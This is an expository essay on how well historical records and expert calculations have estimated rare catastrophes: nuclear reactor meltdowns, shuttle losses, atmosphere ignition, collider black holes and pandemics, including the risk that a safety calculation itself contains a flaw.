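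Other authors count differently. Rose and Sweeting count four core melts in power reactors because they treat Fukushima as one accident, leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, and include a 1967 British accident that Raju does not list. Wheatley and colleagues count five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima.

| Count | Accidents | Rate as published | Rate to the end of 2025 |
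|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 5,200 |

Fukushima can count as one accident or three, depending on the purpose. Raju is right that an average rate per reactor must include all three melted cores, since all three reactors contributed to the operating years. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, so together they provide little more evidence about the true rate than a single accident would.

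Counting Fukushima once, if the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 all along, the chance of at least six accidents by the end of 2025, as on Raju's list, would be about 1 in 1,400. The chance of at least four, as on Rose and Sweeting's list, would be 2%, and the chance of at least three, the number that appear on every list, would be 9%. The study's figure was therefore probably too low for the world's reactors, by a factor of four to eight as the rates in the table suggest. That error would be large for an insurer, but it is much smaller than the gap between the estimates of 1965, which differed by many orders of magnitude.

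Raju's main target was a set of much lower figures. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its new EPR reactor at 1 in 1.4 million, the American company Westinghouse put that of its AP1000 at 1 in 2 million, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju started from the assumption that all accident rates were equally plausible and updated it on the record. For n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below some very low value r is then approximately

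(rT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

With Fukushima counted once, n is 6. For r = 1 in 10 million, the result is about 4 in 10²⁴. Raju concluded from the record that the industry's figures were almost certainly wrong.

The formula shows that the average reactor of the past had an accident rate far above 1 in 10 million. But the companies' claims were about new designs, and six of the eight accidents happened in reactors that started up before 1980. Raju tried to meet this objection with a second model, in which the accident rate falls as the industry gains experience. He capped the total improvement at a factor of 50. Areva's figure would make the EPR about 740 times as safe as the average in his record, so his cap rules out an improvement of that size whatever the evidence. The astronomical odds are therefore little evidence about the EPR's safety.

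There are better reasons to doubt such low figures. In other industries, early experience with new designs has sometimes contradicted the calculated rates. Raju mentions that Boeing expected the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but that they did so twice in the first 52,000. A calculation that gives a rate of 1 in 10 million can also be more likely to contain a serious mistake than to be right.

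Raju also compared the reactor suppliers' risk estimates with their willingness to accept liability. Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. If the chance of an accident was 1 in 10 million a year, insuring a reactor for the whole amount should have cost around 2,500 rupees a year, a trivial sum for a company that sells reactors. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even part of the liability. Raju acknowledges that they may have feared a future government would ignore the cap, but their refusal is hard to reconcile with a belief in their own estimates.

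### Old plants, new plants and near-accidents

The NRC replies that such counts pool reactors that have little in common. Siu and colleagues point out that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats every plant as identical and assumes that none has changed since it opened. Calculated rates for American plants alone range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on design, site and surrounding hazards. Plants also made many changes after Three Mile Island, some because a PRA had found a weakness. Of the eight accidents on Raju's list, three (Chernobyl and the two at Saint-Laurent) happened in graphite reactors very different from those in the Reactor Safety Study.

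The objection is sound, but pooling less data leaves fewer accidents to count. The United States has had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years at commercial light-water reactors, the type it now uses. From this, Siu and colleagues derive a range for the American rate of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. The average of the recent calculated rates, about 1 in 20,000, falls well within that range. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident over those reactor-years would have been 17%. Three Mile Island is therefore consistent with the calculations, but it doesn't confirm them, because nearly any plausible rate would also be consistent with one accident.

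Siu and colleagues also say that PRAs "do not make predictions", and that an accident along an unlikely path would not prove a model wrong. That is fair for a single path. But the same document gives the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States as about 0.5% a year and, if nothing changes, 5% in ten years. Those are forecasts, and a long enough record can be evidence against them.

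To get more information from the same years, Wheatley and colleagues used precursors, events that would have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each precursor would have ended in core damage, then add these probabilities. If 1,000 reactor-years produced one event with a 10% chance of ending in core damage and twenty with a 0.1% chance each, the expected number of accidents would be 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, or about one per 8,300 reactor-years.

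This method gives a rate of about 1 in 17,000 for America since 1980 and about 1 in 9,000 for northern and western Europe with Canada. For eastern Europe the rate is about 1 in 2,100, even excluding Chernobyl. These figures are mostly higher than the ones operators calculate and lower than the ones critics get by counting melted cores.

Before Three Mile Island, American reactors were much more dangerous. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC estimate, also based on precursors, of 1 in 430 for 1969 to 1979. If that is right, the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 was too low by a factor of more than 40 for the plants of its own time, and it came close to the modern rate largely by luck. Siu and colleagues also call its similarity to current totals mostly a coincidence, because the study did not quantify the risk from fires, floods or earthquakes, which today's totals include.

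Precursor estimates usually take the chance that each event would have ended in core damage from a PRA, so the PRA's mistakes carry over into the estimate. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. For events outside the United States, the researchers had only rough probabilities, which they converted from scores on an international severity scale.

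The other weakness is that some disasters come with little warning. Without the 2011 events at Fukushima, the precursors in Japan, South Korea and India together imply a rate of about 1 in 7,000, not much worse than in western Europe. Including those events raises it to about 1 in 740. An analyst who counted precursors in 2010 would have had no reason to single out the region.

### The space shuttle

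Bartel writes that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from them at about the time the nuclear industry took them up, because the resulting probabilities were so uncertain. For the shuttle, NASA officials preferred what they called engineering judgement.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets had failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to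 lose only one.

The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. Columbia was the second loss, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Over 135 flights, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 implies 1.35 losses, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies 0.00135. The 110 flights after Challenger are a slightly fairer test than the whole record, because Feynman reported the estimates after that accident and hindsight may have influenced the engineers. The chance of exactly one loss in those 110 flights was 37% at the engineers' rate and 0.11% at the managers' rate, a ratio of more than 300.

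Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's later PRA of the shuttle and 30 years of experience to estimate how dangerous the flights had been. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mainly after the Challenger and Columbia accidents revealed what needed fixing, and by the end it was almost ten times lower. Since the programme averaged about 1 loss in 68 flights, the early risk was probably well above 1 in 100.

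The engineers came much closer than their managers partly because some of them used a base rate. The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public during launches, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. Every shuttle had two boosters, so the risk from the boosters alone was twice as high. NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

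The engineers also interpreted warnings differently from the managers. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, which were not supposed to erode. Managers treated each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The builders had not expected any crack, so they did not understand the bridge and had no reason to assume that the next crack would be no deeper.

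Some engineers also gave low estimates. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the chance of a mission-ending engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a chance of at least 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting the problems NASA already knew about.

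No shuttle was ever lost to a main engine failure. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 26% chance of completing all 135 flights without such a loss, so the record is weak evidence of who was right about the engines. It does settle the argument about the shuttle as a whole, because the managers' estimate of the risk was so low that one more loss was enough to discredit it.

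## The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

A calculated accident rate of 1 in 10 million, like the one Indian officials gave for the Kudankulam reactors, is useful only if the calculation is right. The chance that analysts have made a serious mistake is usually far above 1 in 10 million. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how this affects estimates of very small probabilities.

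Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument for safety is sound. The analysts' calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), which also allows for a flaw:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The reader's estimate should then be

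0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second product, which puts a floor under the estimate however small the calculated risk is.

| Calculated risk | Risk allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
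| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million |

Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. If analysts calculated that a disaster was 99.9999% certain, the chance of a flaw in their argument would reduce that figure. Ord and colleagues concentrate on claims that a disaster is nearly impossible, where doubt tends to raise the estimate because almost any other value is higher.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the 1 in a billion, and a 10% chance that 1 in a million is right. The overall estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

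### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity. They then build a model, which includes some bodies and ignores others, and finally they do the arithmetic. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

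The physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but the true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A mistake in calculation destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999, because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

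Retractions give one indication of how common such flaws are. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the articles in a large biomedical database, but one statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. To estimate how often people slip in arithmetic, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases even though lives depend on it. They assume that risk analysts make 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations, because analysts are probably more careful and have more time to check. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

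These rates come from other kinds of work, and they mix fatal errors with ones that rarely overturn a conclusion, such as rounding errors. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to use the same definition of "flaw" when estimating the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw. Counting every slip makes flaws more common but lowers the risk given a flaw, compared with counting only mistakes that destroy the argument.

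Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, as an example of a failed model. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and a Japanese fishing crew, one of whom died. In the usual account, the designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would feed the explosion but overlooked a reaction in the other form of lithium, lithium-7.

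Bates and Chadwick (2024) conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this account is false, though even internal Los Alamos documents repeated it for decades. The designers did know little about lithium-7, and Los Alamos's estimate of how readily the reaction occurs rose more than sixfold within months of the test. But when Bates and Chadwick's laboratory simulated the test with modern software, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at the rival laboratory in Livermore got similar results with different software. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood. Bravo is still good evidence that experts can be wrong by a factor of two about a dangerous experiment, but it is no longer an example of a known omission.

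### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build a nuclear bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to cross the country by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

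*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a gap in Bethe's calculation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945.

In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case for safety in a secret report. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. They compared the two rates at a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. They deliberately exaggerated how readily the nuclei would react, and losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the temperature rose. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but left open a "distant possibility" that the air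 might burn in some less simple way. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

Their pessimistic assumptions protected them against wrong numbers in the model, but not against a process missing from it. Other work helped with both problems. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In the March 1946 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a few months before the report, Bethe had already compared the bomb with the stars. He argued that nuclear reactions would be rarer in the material around a bomb than in stars, and that even in the Sun, hydrogen and carbon react so slowly that the carbon would last several million years. This comparison gives a reason for confidence that does not depend on calculating every energy loss correctly.

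A number from this episode still circulates. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 report of an interview with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about "three in one million", and calculation put it "slightly less". Three in a million was his limit, and Buck did not give the calculated figure. Horgan's article misstates the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

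Compton may not have had any such calculation. Bethe said that Compton never saw his work or Konopinski's better version, and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what anyone believed in 1945.

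Bethe also rejected giving a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. He was right that the laws of physics either allow the reaction or do not. But a subjective probability can describe uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as a distant digit of π that nobody has calculated, and in 1945 physicists were still missing relevant facts. Soon after the war, Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". That was the better statement at the time, and "impossible" became reasonable as measurements and independent arguments accumulated.

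### The Large Hadron Collider

Particle colliders raised a similar fear. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory near New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and its safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways the collider might destroy the world. The collisions might create a black hole, tip empty space into a lower energy state, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.

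Dar, De Rujula and colleagues calculated that the strangelet risk was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in their argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The safety case relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but observers could find themselves only on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues count the gap as a proven flaw in an important safety argument. If it was a flaw, correcting it did not change the conclusion. It may not have been one if, as Thomas holds, survival is itself evidence of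 safety.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which the European laboratory CERN started in 2008, was far more powerful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) traces how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group replied that such black holes would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. A respected theorist questioned that prediction the following year, and CERN commissioned new work.

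Johnson, a legal scholar, suspects that the physicists were defending a conclusion they had already reached, and CERN's John Ellis did call the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". One of the safety arguments failed within two years and another lost some of its authority within a year, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would have been too low an estimate for either. Neither setback showed that the collider was dangerous.

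CERN published a much stronger case in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) started from cosmic rays, some of which hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. They calculated that these rays have repeated the LHC's whole programme of collisions about 100,000 times over the planet's history. One important difference is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay.

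Ellis and colleagues therefore added further lines of defence:

- Black holes this small should evaporate almost instantly.
- If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays and come to no harm.
- If they somehow lost their charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and such stars have survived for far longer than a dangerous black hole would allow.

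CERN gave no probability in its published reviews, and one of its senior scientists told the *New Yorker* that officials were instructed to say zero. But Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the 2008 review, mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. As Johnson notes, this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would still exist if dangerous black holes were possible. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the astronomical argument is flawed and that the star would have survived even if such black holes were possible. The star's survival then favours safety by a factor of about 1,000 rather than 10⁴⁰. That is still strong evidence, and other arguments can add to it.

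### How independent arguments lower the floor

If three arguments for safety each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all of them, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Similarly, emergency generators that share a fuel tank can all fail at once if the tank is empty.

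The arguments for the LHC's safety share some sources of error. Mangano co-wrote both the review and the main paper it relied on, so his mistakes or biases could have affected both. But the physics makes two of the arguments less likely to fail together. The process that would make a black hole lose its charge relies on much the same principles as Hawking radiation. If Hawking radiation does not exist, black holes would probably keep their charge, and the Earth's survival would then be evidence that they are harmless. The third argument, from dense stars, relies on astronomical observations and covers the case in which the other two fail.

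Using separate teams reduces the risk of shared mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team argue that there is a danger while another tries to judge the risk objectively. The Livermore check of the Castle Bravo simulations followed the same principle.

### Guessing the risk if the argument fails

The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), because nobody knows its value. In the first example, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion lowers the result from 1 in a million to almost exactly the safety report's 1 in a billion. A critic can fairly object that the formula replaces the analysts' calculation with the reader's guess.

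The formula still shows what someone must believe to accept the calculated figure. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, a reader can accept a risk of 1 in a billion only if, setting the report's argument aside, they would still put the risk well below 1 in a million. That belief needs support from outside the argument. The natural guide is what a well-informed person would have estimated before reading the report, because the failure of an argument for safety is not in itself a reason to raise that estimate.

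The accident record gives a rough estimate of the risk if a reactor safety calculation is wrong, since past reactors have melted down about once in 2,600 reactor-years. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the calculation is worthless, and reactors in that case melt down at the past rate, the probability of a meltdown is at least 1 in 260,000 per reactor-year. A figure of 1 in 10 million is then not credible without much stronger support. Lottery odds can be just as small, but they are credible because they come from a simple procedure that people have repeated many times.

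Ord and colleagues applied the test to the LHC. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A), the chance of disaster given a flaw, must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, but there was one. A dangerous black hole would require extra dimensions, a failure of Hawking radiation and an unknown way of losing charge, and a mistake in the astronomy would not make any of these more likely. Their doubts about the collider therefore went too far, although their demand for outside checks was reasonable.

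Most estimates of AI catastrophe are too large for a 1 in 1,000 chance of error to matter, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls them "very far from tiny". But arguments about AI are much less secure than calculations in physics, so the chance of a flaw may be closer to one half, which can substantially change high estimates too. If an argument has an even chance of being sound, and catastrophe is 90% likely if it is sound and 2% likely if it is not, the overall estimate is 46%. One AI expert in the survey that titotal describes put the chance of human extinction within five years at 1 in 100 billion. Even if that expert's reasoning had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the expert would have to believe that the risk in that case was below 1 in 100 million.

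## Historical frequencies, tested on pandemics

Pandemics have happened often enough that we can estimate the chance of another from the historical record instead of an engineer's calculation. The simplest method is to divide the number of past pandemics by the number of years, but the answer depends on which ones count. *Global health 2050*, the report of a Lancet commission, lists at least four influenza pandemics between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. Including those two, there were at least six in just over a century, or about one every 17 years. The four in between were far less deadly, however. If only pandemics at least as deadly as COVID-19 count, there were two, or about one every 50 years. That estimate is very uncertain, because a count of two is consistent with any rate from about one every 15 years to one every 400 years.

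### Four centuries of epidemics

Analysts can learn more from history by including smaller epidemics, which show how quickly frequency falls as severity rises. Analysts then extend that pattern to severe events too rare to count.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and drugs cut short many later epidemics. They measured each one by its intensity, the yearly deaths per thousand people in the world:

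intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population in thousands)

The 1918 influenza scores 5.7 on this measure. COVID-19 scores 0.33, based on 3.5 million reported deaths in its first 72 weeks.

The intensities are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Among severe epidemics, those at least ten times as intense as a given level are about one-fifth as frequent. For an intensity i above 0.001, the fitted curve gives the chance that an epidemic is at least that intense as

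0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−0.71)

For COVID-19's 0.33, the result is about 2.6%. Judging by the paper's results, there were about 0.3 new epidemics per year between 2000 and 2019. Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance of about 0.8% a year, or one such event in 129 years. An epidemic like that of 1918 should occur about once in 880 years.

These figures depend heavily on the period used. Between 1600 and 1945 there were about 1.1 epidemics a year, and at that rate the same curve would give a 3% yearly chance of a COVID-sized event. Marani and colleagues prefer the recent rate because conditions have changed, but conditions may change again. They cite evidence that diseases now emerge from animals more often than in 1940, and calculate that tripling the rate would roughly triple the risk. The curve also can't cover engineered pathogens, which have no historical record.

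The choice of threshold matters as much. One modelling study suggested that without lockdowns and quarantines, COVID-19 could have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. An epidemic that intense should come only once in 523 years. That figure is the better guide to how rare such a virus is, because most epidemics in the record spread with little to stop them. Intensity also gives little weight to slow epidemics. A disease that kills 30 million people over 40 years scores a twentieth of what it would if it killed them in two years.

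Old records are incomplete too. Death tolls survive for only 182 of the 395 epidemics. For another 105, the only evidence about deaths is what historical accounts suggest, and the researchers treated them all as small. When they changed each known toll at random by up to 50%, the curve barely changed. This suggests that errors in the known tolls matter little, but the test does not account for epidemics that nobody recorded.

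The largest error was in the analysis. Marani and colleagues originally estimated that a COVID-sized event occurs once in 59 years, with a 95% interval of 55 to 64 years. *Correction for Marani et al.* (2023) revised the figure to 129 years, far outside that interval. The interval allowed for errors in the historical death tolls but not for a mistake in the analysis, the same problem that Ord and colleagues identified in safety reports.

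The old numbers still circulate. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* gives a COVID-like pandemic a 2% chance each year, and someone born in 2000 a 38% chance of having lived through one by 2021. In the original paper, 38% was the chance of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 in a 100-year life. The corrected calculation puts that chance at 17%, but the paper's summary still gives 38%.

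Insurers use a different method, borrowed from hurricane models. *Global health 2050* describes a model by Madhav and colleagues that estimates how often a new disease jumps to humans and how it would spread, and simulates tens of thousands of possible pandemics. In 2021 Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics for insurers, put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year. That is roughly 50% over 25 years, compared with 18% on the corrected historical figure. The disagreement will not be settled soon, because even 30 years without such a pandemic would be only about twice as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

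### Warnings before COVID-19

Many people warned before 2020 that another pandemic would come. They were right, but predicting this was much easier than predicting when it would come or how bad it would be. At a rate of one pandemic every 17 years, the chance of at least one in 30 years is over 80%.

In July 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The survey was informal, and its organisers advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. The median answers for the single worst pandemic of each kind were:

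| Deaths | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 60% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

If COVID-19 counts as natural, the first of these events happened within 12 years, but the 60% forecast was still lower than the historical rate implied. Spread evenly over the period, 60% amounts to about 1% a year. Influenza had killed around a million people or more in each of three pandemics since 1900 (1918, 1957 and 1968), a rate of nearly 3% a year, which implied a 92% chance by 2100. The participants may have expected modern medicine to help, or may not have looked up the base rate.

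The conference participants were much more pessimistic about extreme pandemics. Their median estimates imply that natural pandemics killing a billion people are about 1/18 as frequent as those killing a million. Marani and colleagues' curve would put the ratio at about 1/140, if it holds that far beyond anything in the record. Compared with history, the participants gave too little weight to ordinary pandemics and possibly too much to enormous ones. COVID-19 tested only their estimate for a million deaths.

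The British government's 2017 National Risk Register gave pandemic influenza the highest severity rating and a high likelihood, with 20,000 to 750,000 expected deaths. It listed new infectious diseases as a separate and much milder risk, with up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 75,000 people in Britain, which was well within the range for influenza but about 750 times the upper figure for a new disease. The register was right that a deadly respiratory pandemic was a leading risk to the country, but wrong about which kind of virus could cause one.

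The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for a pandemic, but did not forecast one. The United States ranked first and Britain second. Both had recorded a little over 1,100 COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020. The world had recorded about 450 per million after 72 weeks, well into 2021. Older populations and better counting of deaths in rich countries explain part of the gap. Even so, a high score clearly did not mean that a country would have a low death rate. The index measured things like laboratories and plans, but could not measure whether a government would act quickly or people would cooperate.

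### Forecasts made during the pandemic

Once the virus was spreading, forecasters had to predict only how bad the pandemic would get, not whether or when one would come. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American specialists in modelling infectious disease 13 times between February and May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions.

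On 16 March, when the United States had fewer than 100 COVID-19 deaths, the pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The count McAndrew and Reich used reached 336,802. A model the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by August. The experts' central estimates, between 150,000 and just over 250,000, were also too low, but all five of their pooled ranges for the year's deaths included the outcome. The ranges were wide, with the first starting at 6,000 and the one from the end of March extending to 1.7 million.

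The experts at first did worse on the following week's cases. Their central forecasts in the first four surveys were 51% too low on average, but improved after the researchers began sending the experts feedback. All 13 of the pooled 90% ranges contained the true number. McAndrew and Reich take this as a sign that the ranges may have been too wide, but perfectly calibrated ranges would have about a one in four chance of doing the same.

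The pooled forecast covered a wide range largely because the experts disagreed with each other, and many of them were individually too confident. In the survey of 16 and 17 March, 18 experts estimated the number of cases on 29 March. The actual number was 139,061, which was above the highest estimate given by 15 of them. The upper end of the 80% range published at the time was 81,500.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared the forecasts of 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians with those of 2,086 members of the public. In April 2020, both groups answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year. For each question, people gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If they had been well calibrated,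 about 25% of the ranges would have missed the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess | Experts' ranges that missed | Public's ranges that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |
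| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |

The experts were more accurate than the public on every question, and they also beat the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. Much of their advantage came from knowing roughly how deadly the virus was. The public underestimated the number of infections and overestimated the share of infected people who died, and these errors partly cancelled out in their estimates of total deaths.

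The misses are limited evidence, because Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and the last three outcomes are themselves estimates based on a model. All four questions also concern one pandemic, so a single surprise, such as a severe second wave, could make thousands of ranges miss together. But forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak were also often wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the true number of deaths, and those forecasts tended to be too high. Experts on epidemics tend to give ranges that are too narrow, though they do not seem to err consistently towards alarm or complacency.

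*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the case models hosted by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, two studies in Europe found that groups of people predicted COVID-19 cases better than models did, but predicted deaths worse than the models' combined forecast.

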